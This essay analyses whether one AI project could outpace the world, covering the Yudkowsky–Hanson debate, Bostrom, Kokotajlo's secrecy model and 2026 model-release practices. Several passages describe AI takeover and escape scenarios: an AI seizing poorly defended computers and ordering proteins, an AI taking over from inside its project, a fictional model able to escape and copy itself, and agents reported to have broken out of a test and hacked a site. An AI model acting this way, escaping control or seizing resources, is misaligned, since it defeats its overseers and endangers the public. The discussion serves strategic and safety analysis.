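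Yudkowsky granted that such machines might arrive in stages. A country might first build factories that made 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 90%, with its rivals close behind at each stage, so no country would suddenly gain an overwhelming lead.

He thought AI could take a quicker route. If an AI took over poorly defended computers, the extra computing power could turn slow self-improvement into an explosion. It might also find a service with almost unlimited demand, rent a huge amount of computing power and use only half of it to earn the rent. Later it could send DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and use the proteins to build molecular machinery. Hanson replied that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins.

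Hanson had criticised this way of thinking in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky means self-sufficiency). He argued that futurists tended to imagine space colonies, factories and programs that needed little from anyone else. He agreed that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but so were small groups that traded, and the trading groups remained far ahead. He also saw no general law that production becomes more local. In the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers. Personal computers then spread, and by 2008 computing was moving back towards large centres.

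Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that a good enough design could give a desktop computer roughly human ability. Such a design may exist, but the models developers have now depend on vast data centres. The idea of renting computing power and using half of it to pay the bills is close to what AI companies now do, but it requires customers, so it doesn't help an isolated project.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a project to make its own chips, though, only to have enough of them to last until the intelligence explosion is over. If better software can complete the explosion in three months, the project can manage without suppliers for that long, but if it takes five years, the project will probably have to buy several new generations of chips.

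### A cycle too short for sale or copying

The speed of a self-improvement loop depends on how long each round takes, as well as on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Yudkowsky described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If undelayed neutrons alone had produced the same average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

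Yudkowsky made a similar point about research in the debate with Hanson, arguing that a one-day lead can be large when the researchers are fast enough. His example used emulations, which are working copies of human brains that run on computers. Suppose one country gets its emulations to do useful research a day before anyone else, and they think ten thousand times as fast as people. In the first hour they do about a year's work and raise their speed to a hundred thousand times human. In the second hour they do more than ten years' work. Yudkowsky didn't expect this particular future, and he noted that the first emulations would give no special advantage if slow computers limited them to a hundredth of human speed.

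At such speeds, a project might also have no reason to sell its discoveries. Yudkowsky imagined a discovery that its owner could use to take control of the world within five seconds. A rival might offer a billion dollars for it after one second, but the owner would gain more by refusing and waiting another four seconds. This assumes that the owner wants as much as possible for itself and doesn't share the rival's goals.

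In the debate he distinguished three kinds of technological landscape, which differ in what sharing can prevent.

| Landscape | If projects share | If projects keep their gains |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Somewhat steep | Nobody dominates | One project pulls ahead and dominates |
| With upward cliffs | One project can still break away after a late discovery | One project dominates |

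He placed molecular manufacturing in the middle row and AI in the bottom one. Isolation brings dominance only in the lower two rows. By 2013 he accepted that AI might be close enough to the boundary for policy to decide the outcome, for example by giving one well-meaning project more money, chips and researchers than its rivals.

Hanson wasn't persuaded that AI belonged in the bottom row. He pointed out that people can treat any big technology as a fight to the finish once they expect others to do so, and that careless talk of such a fight could start one. He thought it would take a very good argument to show that AI was far more prone to this than every earlier technology, and he hadn't yet heard one.

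Christiano later argued that we should expect a slower start, because someone will have an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone has one that is great at it. Suppose the first round of self-improvement takes a year, each later round takes half as long as the one before, and a customer needs three months to put a new improvement to use. The first three rounds last 21 months, which leaves time to sell and adopt the results of each. All the remaining rounds, however many there are, fit into the next three months. Trade would therefore keep the rest of the world close behind the project for most of the process, and Yudkowsky's argument would apply at the end.

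As Ord's point about cycle times implies, that final rush happens only if the rounds can keep getting shorter. An AI that could edit its own code while it ran might complete a round in minutes. Today's developers have to train and test a new model, which often takes months, though they can add some improvements to an existing one. If no round could take less than three months, the customer in the example could always keep up. Faster chips and better training methods may shorten the rounds, but so far the rounds have been long enough for companies to sell one model while they work on the next.

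### Bostrom's comparison of the gap with the takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the leading project would get a decisive strategic advantage. He compares the usual gap between competing projects with the length of the takeoff, the period in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. His answer doesn't depend on whether improvements suit other designs. To estimate the gap, he looks at earlier races to build nuclear weapons and rockets, in which countries were often years apart. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

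If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before any other begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time. For anything in between, either outcome is possible.

Suppose the nearest rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind, and that ability rises a thousandfold during the takeoff. The table shows how far ahead the leader is when it finishes the takeoff. One column assumes steady exponential growth, and the last assumes accelerating growth with an exponent of 2, as in the earlier example of increasing returns.

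| Length of takeoff | Where the rival is when the leader finishes | Leader's advantage, steady growth | Leader's advantage, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Nearly six months from starting | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| One year | Halfway through | 32 times | 500 times |
| Ten years | Six months from the end | 1.4 times | 51 times |

The time lead is six months in every row. With a one-week takeoff, the leader has nearly half a year in which it is the only project with such an AI. With a ten-year takeoff and steady growth, it is only 40% ahead. But the last column shows that the lead also depends on when the growth happens. If most of it comes near the end, even a ten-year takeoff leaves a rival far behind for a while. Yudkowsky expected a late spike like this, and thought it could turn a seven-day lead into a very large gap.

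The leader would also have to use its advantage before the six months were over. Yudkowsky made this point about a group that has self-copying machines a week before anyone else. The group would still have to design weapons or some other means of control, which might take much longer than a week, and other countries would still have their nuclear missiles. Kokotajlo reports another common objection, that weaker projects would form coalitions against the leader.

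Hanson's main reply to Bostrom was that the rest of the world would keep improving too. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group, found support for this in Bostrom's own account. Bostrom defines a "crossover" after which the AI contributes most of its own improvement. Before the crossover, Grace observed, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The leader would then reach the crossover with competitors close behind. In a comment on her notes, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a takeoff, he saw little reason to regard AI as exceptional.

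Events since then don't settle how long the takeoff will last, because people disagree about when it starts. If it starts when AI writes most of a developer's code, Anthropic has already been in it for some time without leaving its competitors behind, which rules out the one-week case. If it starts only when AI can do the research without people, even a very short takeoff is still possible.

Isolation can change both quantities that Bostrom compares, the length of the takeoff and the size of the lead. It lengthens the lead only if it delays the rival by more than it delays the project itself. Suppose that in the one-year takeoff, with the rival six months behind, the leader withdraws from trade and hides its methods. The rival can no longer copy them and finishes three months later than it otherwise would, but the leader loses revenue and needs 18 months instead of 12. The lead shrinks from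 six months to three. If the lost revenue had delayed the leader by only one month, the lead would have grown to eight months.

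## The view that keeping ideas secret can preserve a lead

Yudkowsky's argument that one project could win depended on improvements that outsiders couldn't use, and Bostrom's depended on a takeoff that finished before the nearest rival caught up. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a project might win without either condition by keeping its own ideas secret while still using everyone else's, even if progress was as gradual and widespread as Christiano expected.

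He was mainly worried that an AI with goals of its own might take over from inside the leading project. A project that did control its AI might choose not to dominate anyone, and could instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

### How far ahead is far enough

Kokotajlo began with military history. He borrowed the Elo ratings used to rank chess players, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world in 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. No state conquered the world of its own time, because other great powers were always close behind.

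If a 30-year lead was enough at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and about four months when it is a hundred times as fast. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910 because the industry of the time couldn't supply its tanks. Kokotajlo granted that this might be right. Another reader pointed out that his examples were great powers, which already made up a large part of the world. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's wealth and ruled it three years later. But large local armies fought alongside Cortés, so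 the case is poor evidence for what a small group can do with better technology alone.

### Leading without out-innovating the world

Hanson had argued that a small project could overtake the world only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo used a simple model to show that a project can lead without doing this. Each project finds new ideas at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard them. It can use all the public ideas plus the ones it has hoarded, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas.

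Suppose the rest of the world publishes 90 useful ideas a year. The leading project finds 10 more and keeps them secret, while its nearest rival finds 9 and does the same. The leader then gains 100 ideas a year and the rival 99. Everyone else together finds almost ten times as many ideas as the leader, but the leader still knows more than any of them, and its lead over the rival grows by one idea each year.

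Kokotajlo left the feedback from AI to research out of this first version, but he expected it to widen the gap because the project with the most ideas would also find new ones fastest. The model also assumes that the leader gets the other 90 ideas for free. When Christiano raised his objection about trade, Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy what it needed while its funding lasted. The argument therefore requires a project to keep its secrets and pay its bills for several years without selling what it has found.

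### Why leaks might not keep pace

Kokotajlo claimed that leaks and spying would become only slightly more frequent while progress became ten to a hundred times as fast, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments and use much the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project, yet its own bomb came four years after the American one. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints past customs officers, but he thought it was much harder to stop leaks from a whole economy than from one company.

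If a thief always needs a year to make use of a stolen idea, the idea is a year out of date by then at today's pace of progress. If progress were ten times as fast, the idea would be behind by as much progress as now takes ten years. As progress speeds up, leaks that take the same amount of time therefore help a rival less.

Kokotajlo defended this claim again in the discussion of Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025). He added that once AI does all the research, no human knows the secrets, so there is nobody for a spy to recruit. Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought that copying would speed up as much as inventing, because a copier has the finished product to study and can use AI too. Kokotajlo had been imagining human engineers trying to copy a superintelligence's work. He expected rivals with AI six months behind to copy faster than people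 could, but more slowly than the leader invented. So secrets are easier to keep with a large lead than with a small one, because close rivals have AI that is nearly as good at copying as the leader's is at inventing.

### Paying for secrecy

Kokotajlo also claimed that the pressure to make money wouldn't increase tenfold. When he wrote, DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He thought a leading project could run on similar funding for about five years.

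Christiano and another reader doubted that this would work if AI was making the economy grow very fast. Suppose an investor who owns 1% of the world's wealth pays for a secret project and earns nothing from it, while everyone else's wealth doubles every year. After three years the investor owns about an eighth of 1%, and can no longer afford the share of the world's chips that the project had at the start.

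Kokotajlo came to accept that a project's lead would shrink along with its relative funding. He saw two ways a project could avoid this. A government could tax the growing economy and give the money to a secret project, whose budget would then grow with everyone else's income. Or AI might speed up AI research for some time before it did much for the rest of the economy, so the project's investors would not become poorer relative to others until later. The first way fits Christiano's exception for major states. The second requires AI research to depend more on ideas than on chips and energy, which Christiano denied.

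They also disagreed about whether the other projects could unite against the leader. Kokotajlo thought AI research depended heavily on a few clever people talking face to face, which is harder to organise across a coalition than an embargo on goods. A coalition would also have to keep its own ideas from the leader, and thousands of organisations would leak more than one would. He pointed out that the second to tenth most powerful countries could always unite against the first, but seldom do. He expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength instead. That is a strange expectation if one project is going to dominate, because such coalitions would keep one another in check, as the great powers did.

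### The mistake

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies start keeping their ideas secret. The top company is a year ahead of the second, but leaks cut its lead to six months by the middle of the takeoff. He wrote that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at his own speed-up of ten to a hundred times, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years, so the lead meets his 30-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

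He found a more serious error himself. He had confused a project's lead in ideas with its lead in time, assuming that a project three years ahead before the takeoff could still be three years ahead once everything had sped up.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car passes each point three seconds after the first. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for public ideas, which push the leader and the rival forward at the same time.

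To see the effect in the earlier example, suppose the leader is already 300 ideas ahead when everyone's research becomes ten times as fast.

| | Before the speed-up | One year after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas the world publishes each year | 90 | 900 |
| Ideas the leader adds in secret each year | 10 | 100 |
| Ideas the rival adds in secret each year | 9 | 90 |
| Idea lead | 300 | 310 |
| Time the rival needs to gain that many ideas | About 3 years | About 0.3 years |

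The leader has lost no secrets and has added ten ideas to its lead. But the rival now gains 990 ideas a year instead of 99, so it needs less than four months to reach the leader's present level.

By Kokotajlo's standard, the leader needs to be three years ahead in a world that moves ten times as fast, which is a lead of 2,970 ideas, but it is only 310 ahead. The speed-up cut both the lead it needs, from 30 years to three, and the lead it has, from three years to 0.3, so it still has only about a tenth of what it needs. The original argument had applied the speed-up only to the lead it needs. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

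He still thought that a short lead might be decisive and that such leads were common. He also listed advantages that might help a leader stay ahead. A large company can lobby for regulations that hold back its competitors, a known leader attracts staff and investors, and a product with many users brings in data. An isolated project would lose much of these advantages, because it can hardly attract people by being the leader if it hides how far ahead it is, and it gets no user data if it has no users.

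### When each project speeds itself up

The time lead in the table shrank because both projects got the speed-up at the same time. If each project has to produce its own speed-up, the rival gets none until its own AI is good enough to provide it.

The effect is clearest in the last few months of the earlier example, where two projects are accelerating and one is a year behind the other. After t years, the leader's level is 1/(10 − t) and the follower's is 1/(11 − t).

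| Year | Leader's level | Follower's level | Leader's level divided by follower's | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1 year |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 1 year |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 year |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 1 year |

For nine years the leader hardly seems to be winning, and then within months it is eleven times as capable as the follower.

Some limit has to stop this growth before year ten. If the limit is a level of 10, the leader reaches it in year 9.9 and the follower one year later. The leader is at least twice as capable as the follower from year 9 to year 10.8. After that the gap closes quickly, so the leader has less than two years to turn its advantage into lasting power.

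This result can change if the leader publishes its ideas or sells access to its AI. If the follower can use the leader's AI for its own research, it no longer has to wait a year for the speed-up. Secrecy therefore helps a leader most when its progress is accelerating mainly because of its own work, and much less when most of the acceleration comes from ideas that everyone shares.

### The share of progress made in-house

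Most projects fall between these two examples. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo guessed that a decisive advantage was still likely if one company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

The hoarding example gives a rough test of this guess. The table shows how long the leader must keep hoarding to turn a lead worth three years at the old pace into one worth 30. It assumes no further feedback, so research stays ten or a hundred times as fast throughout.

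| Yearly ideas at the old pace: public, leader's secret, rival's secret | Research 10 times as fast | Research 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 10, 9 | 267 years | 27 years |
| 70, 30, 27 | 87 years | 9 years |
| 70, 30, 5 | 8 years | 10 months |

In the last two rows the leader makes 30% of its progress in-house, but the time it needs differs by a factor of about eleven. It matters a great deal whether the nearest rival also has a large hoard. Kokotajlo's 30% might be enough for a company with no close competitor if research becomes fast enough, but it probably wouldn't be enough for one of two similar companies.

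*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides some evidence on how much secret methods have contributed so far. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and compares each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with its training compute, release date and developer. Lasting differences between developers explained about 14% of the variation in scores across all the models. Among the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance.

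A project can buy compute without having any secrets, so these results suggest that secret methods did little to create the leads of that period. But the developer effect includes only advantages that lasted the whole time. A new secret that improved one model would count as a feature of that model, and such features explained a large part of the variation. The data also end before AI was doing much of the research.

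Mertens and colleagues also estimate that progress shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient over roughly 20 months. At that rate, a secret method that doubles a project's efficiency gives it a lead of about seven months. If shared progress became ten times as fast, the same method would give it a lead of about three weeks.

Secrecy can also reduce the supply of public ideas. Kokotajlo's model keeps that supply fixed, even though several leading companies in his scenario start keeping their ideas secret. Suppose those companies had produced 50 of the 90 public ideas a year and now withhold them. The rival then gains 49 ideas a year instead of 99, so the leader's 300-idea lead is worth about six years instead of three. The lead is longer in years because everyone, including the leader, is gaining ideas more slowly.

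Burtsev simulated a similar trade-off with three research organisations. When they shared little, the leader gradually pulled ahead, and the first organisation took 6.1 years to get from general human-level ability to superintelligence. When they shared a lot, this took 2.8 years, even though Burtsev gave them 20% less research effort. The numbers are illustrative, but the result suggests why a closed project should worry about rivals that share with one another.

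How much a leader gains from secrecy also depends on how much its rival copies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that trails the leader in AI and advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap *G*. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at this rate:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Copying slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. Gan considers a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. These two assumptions imply that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from copying at first. If the leader could prevent all copying, the follower would need about 29 months to catch up through its own research in this simple version, more than twice as long. The delay is this large only because Gan's starting assumptions make the follower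 so dependent on copying.

### Whether power depends on ideas or time

A reader of Kokotajlo's correction asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the idea lead after all. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and suggested a test. If it does, the number of years' lead a country needed to dominate others should have fallen in step with the rising pace of invention.

In his own example both measures give the same answer, because 310 ideas is about a tenth of the 2,970 the leader needs and 0.3 years is about a tenth of three years. They give different answers when an advantage takes a fixed time to use, like the weapons in Yudkowsky's example. A leader that needs six months to build them may never get to use its 310 ideas, because its rival will catch up in less than four months.

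Time also matters for defence. In another example from Gan, two countries agree to stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and the follower breaks the agreement in secret. The follower needs 12 months to catch the leader if it breaks the agreement at the start, 8.6 months if it does so after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The leader is ahead by the same amount in each case, but after two years it has about half as long to notice and respond.

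A small time lead can still be a large advantage if progress is fast enough. Davidson estimated that in a very rapid software intelligence explosion, a six-month lead would give a project about a million times as much effective compute. He compared this to having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. Whether a country could use this to outgrow the rest of the world also depends on its factories and trade.

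Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being one step ahead would be decisive. They think AI may improve so continuously that no single step gives its owner control over everyone who is a step behind. A leader would also have to overcome its opponents' nuclear weapons, and well-equipped rivals might steal its model. The point about continuous progress is weaker if growth accelerates, because a fixed time lead then covers more and more steps. The other two objections apply at any speed of growth, and a theft could erase most of a lead in ideas in one day.

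Kokotajlo thought a company might not have to fight a war, because it might gain control of its own government through lobbying and activism, using AI to help persuade people. This would require a smaller technological advantage than defeating a nuclear power, but officials and voters wouldn't change their minds a hundred times as fast if research sped up that much. In 2025 Kokotajlo still thought a lead of three to six months might be enough, and gave the first months of Donald Trump's second term as an example of how quickly politics can change.

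## The view that a project should sell access and keep its methods

Christiano warned that a project that sells nothing will run short of money, and Kokotajlo warned that a project that shares its ideas will lose its lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo listed both effects among the things that shorten or lengthen a lead. A company can partly avoid both problems by charging people to use its AI without telling them how it works. Ben Hoffman worked out how such a company should divide its effort between research and earning money. Later writers added that it might keep its best system for its own research and sell the second-best.

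### How much effort should go into earning money

In Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a project needs software S, which it has to write itself, and hardware H, which it has to buy. Together they determine its capability X:

X = S^α·H^β

The exponents α and β measure how much each input affects capability. A 1% improvement in software raises capability by about α%, and a 1% increase in hardware raises it by about β%. The project spends a share A of its effort on software and 1 − A on earning money for hardware. One unit of effort produces either b units of software or c units of hardware.

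The best value of A follows in three steps:

1. An extra unit of effort spent on software raises capability by a proportion αb/S. If the project spends that unit on earning money instead, capability rises by βc/H.
2. Whenever one of these is larger, the project should move effort towards it. At the best split they are equal, so the ratio of hardware to software, H/S, equals βc/(αb).
3. To keep that ratio as it grows, the project must add hardware and software in the same proportion. It adds c(1 − A) of hardware for every bA of software, so (1 − A)/A = β/α, which gives A = α/(α + β).

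The price of chips affects only c, which cancels out in the last step, so it doesn't change the best split. If software matters three times as much as hardware, three quarters of the effort should go into software. The project should give up earning money altogether only if hardware doesn't matter at all.

Suppose both exponents are 1, the project starts with one unit of each input, and each unit of effort adds one more unit of either. With ten units of effort, a project that works only on its software reaches 11 × 1 = 11. If it divides its effort evenly, it reaches 6 × 6 = 36. The cost of isolation depends heavily on how much work the project does before it stops:

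| Units of effort | All on software | Even split | Advantage of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 11 | 36 | 3.3 times |
| 100 | 101 | 2,601 | 26 times |

A project can therefore withstand a short period of isolation much more easily than a long one. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of an explosion that ends before the project needs new chips. In Hoffman's full model, the AI itself does the work, so a more capable project also has more effort to put into the next round, and the gap grows faster than in the table.

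Hoffman also lets the project borrow. If investors in the ten-unit example pay for four units of hardware, the project should put seven units of effort into software and three into earning money, which gets it to 8 × 8 = 64. If they pay for ten units, it should put all its effort into software, which gets it to 11 × 11 = 121 with no customers. So in the model, a project should trade only if its investors won't cover its hardware bill.

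The model leaves out leaks and, because it contains only one project, any benefit a rival gets from what the project sells. Both omissions make selling look safer than it is. However, Hoffman's assumption that software isn't for sale makes the formula understate the case for earning money. AI companies hire one another's researchers, buy start-ups and download free models, so money gets them better software as well as more chips.

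### Selling the second-best system

A developer usually has several systems at once, so it can use the newest for its own research and sell an older or smaller one. Kokotajlo expects a company with superhuman AI to do this. Its customers would get the second-best AI in the world, and anyone who refused to deal with the company would be left with the third-best, which might be far worse.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Behind Closed Doors* why a company's best system might be worth more if kept for internal use. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest workers. Once a model can do their job, the company could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and the income from selling licences might look small by comparison. Keeping the model off the market also stops competitors from using it to catch up. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*,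 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that weaker models may be much cheaper to run and need far less protection from theft, which makes them convenient to sell.

Whether the strategy works depends on how much each kind of sale helps rivals. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional leading company, OpenBrain. Its model Agent-1 doubles the speed of its research into algorithms, and the next model, Agent-2, triples it. Suppose that a rival's own AI makes the rival's research 1.5 times as fast, and that a rival who buys a better model gets its full benefit. Suppose also that, compared with selling its second-best model, OpenBrain would do 30% less research if it sold nothing and 10% more if it sold its best model.

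| What OpenBrain sells | Speed of its research | Speed of the rival's research | OpenBrain's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, its best | 3.3 | 3 | 1.1 times |
| Agent-1, its second-best | 3 | 2 | 1.5 times |
| Nothing | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 times |

With these numbers, selling the second-best system narrowly beats isolation. Isolation would win if it slowed OpenBrain's research by less than a quarter, as it might with generous government support. But if the rival's own AI already doubled its speed, buying access to Agent-1 would not make it any faster. OpenBrain could then sell Agent-1 and stay 1.5 times as fast as the rival, whereas isolation would leave it only 5% ahead. A project with close competitors therefore has more reason to sell its second-best system than one that is far in front. A company that cares only about its own progress, and not its lead, should sell Agent-2, because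 that makes its research fastest.

OpenBrain would do better still if it could sell Agent-2 to everyone except rival AI developers. Its speed would be 3.3 and the rival's would stay at 1.5, making OpenBrain 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic has tried something similar. When it released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a measure that, without warning users, made the model less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier AI, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. The measure works only if Anthropic can recognise such users, which is difficult because a rival's engineers ask many of the same questions as other programmers.

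The second-best system also has to be better or cheaper than what rivals offer, or few people will pay much for it. But the further it is ahead of rivals' own models, the more it can help those rivals with their research. A reader of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* observed that slightly worse AI is often cheap and good enough, which keeps prices down even for a company with an excellent second-best model.

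An isolated project would also struggle to attract investors, staff and user data. A company that sells an older model largely avoids this problem because it still has users, income and a public reputation. However, its customers would reveal faults in the older model, while only its own staff would be looking for faults in the new one.

### When rivals force a release

*AI 2027* places OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors. At first it keeps Agent-1 for its own research. In early 2026 several companies release models as good as its public one, Agent-0, and one of them is free to download. OpenBrain responds by putting Agent-1 on sale, although it has no better model in reserve. A year later it keeps Agent-2 in-house. By July 2027 its American rivals are selling models nearly as good as the one it had in January. This time OpenBrain already has Agent-3, so it can win back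 the market with Agent-3-mini, which is weaker but ten times cheaper, and keep the full Agent-3 to itself.

A company's lead over its rivals limits how long it can hold a model back. Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind and sells each model as soon as it is ready. If the leader's public model is more than six months old, customers can get a better one from the rival. With a lead of only one month, the leader would have to sell nearly everything it has. But if the rival that is six months behind also holds each model for three months before selling it, the leader can wait nine months instead of six. When one company holds back its models, it becomes easier for the others to do the same, even if they never discuss it.

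A small model can relieve some of this pressure. In September 2026 OpenAI followed its flagship GPT-6 Astra with two cheaper models, Sol and Luna. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained them with methods similar to Astra's. A company that does this can earn money from its newest methods without selling the most capable system those methods can produce. Most customers don't need that system for everyday work and may prefer the lower price.

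Competition can also make a refusal pointless. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over what the military could do with the model. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic lost the customer, which still got a strong model. A company that withholds a product can lose customers to its competitors in the same way, unless the product is much better than anything they have.

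### What leading developers sell, restrict and keep

In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anyone can pay to use Fable 5.2, but it blocks high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, and an older model answers those requests instead. Mythos 5.2 has looser limits, and organisations must apply to one of two verification programmes to use it, although business customers can also use it to look for faults in their own code.

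Outside the blocked subjects, customers lose very little by using the public version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.6% for the public model on a test of scientific research, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The public model costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for the previous version, Fable 5.1, so it cut the price while improving the model, as an ordinary firm in a competitive market would.

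Both companies have also had stronger models that they didn't sell. In August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, its best model at the time. Staff were using both models "heavily" for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September an unreleased OpenAI model more powerful than Astra produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

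| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| On general sale, November 2026 | Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| For approved users | Mythos 5.2 | Astra's strongest hacking abilities, at its first release |
| In-house | Model 2 (August), a research version of Claude (November) | The model behind its prize-problem proof (September) |

So the leading developers do roughly what Kokotajlo predicted, but they haven't kept their models to themselves for unusually long. Stix and colleagues point out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February 2026 and released Fable 5, which has similar abilities, three and a half months later, on 9 June. But AI now improves much faster, so the shorter delay may mean a larger gap in ability between internal and public models. In November, Mills (2026)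 reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale.

### Why they hold models back

The clearest example of a model withheld for safety is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026. It could find tens of thousands of security flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, according to the head of the company's testing team, quoted in Axios's *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic said wider release would depend on better safeguards. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls this the first such delay of a major language model since 2019, when OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of GPT-2 because it feared a flood of false information.

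OpenAI gave a similar reason in August for slowing the release of Astra. It couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level for hacking. It released the model later that month and planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. It then postponed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to gain time to meet its safety criteria, and released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

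In June the US government, which had already restricted Anthropic's newest models, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. The company wanted to sell its best system more widely than it was allowed to, so the case isn't evidence of a strategy of selling the second-best.

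Anthropic gave a more ordinary reason for keeping Model 2 to itself. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to release. This is plausible, because a company that releases a new model every few months may not want to spend time preparing each experiment for customers. But Model 2 still helped Anthropic with coding and data, and competitors couldn't use it.

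Neither company gave competition as its reason in any of these cases. But a delay for safety affects rivals in the same way as a delay for advantage, so the stated reason is weak evidence of the motive. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has both motives. Its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and the company delays the model's release partly because of such dangers and partly to concentrate on its own research.

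A company's reasons are easier to judge if we look at whether it slows down its own work as well as its sales. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public while its own staff used it, which a company would do for either reason. But OpenAI stopped much of its model development for two weeks in 2026 after some of its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its defences. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. A company that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to pause development or delay training.

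Anthropic's choice of what to block also suggests that holding back rivals is not its main aim. If it were, Anthropic would start with the abilities most useful for building AI, but Fable 5.2 blocks hacking and biology, and Anthropic recommends it for machine-learning experiments. The main evidence on the other side is the hidden measure in Fable 5, which was aimed at people building competing models. Even that might have a safety purpose, since a company that fears an AI race may not want to speed up its competitors.

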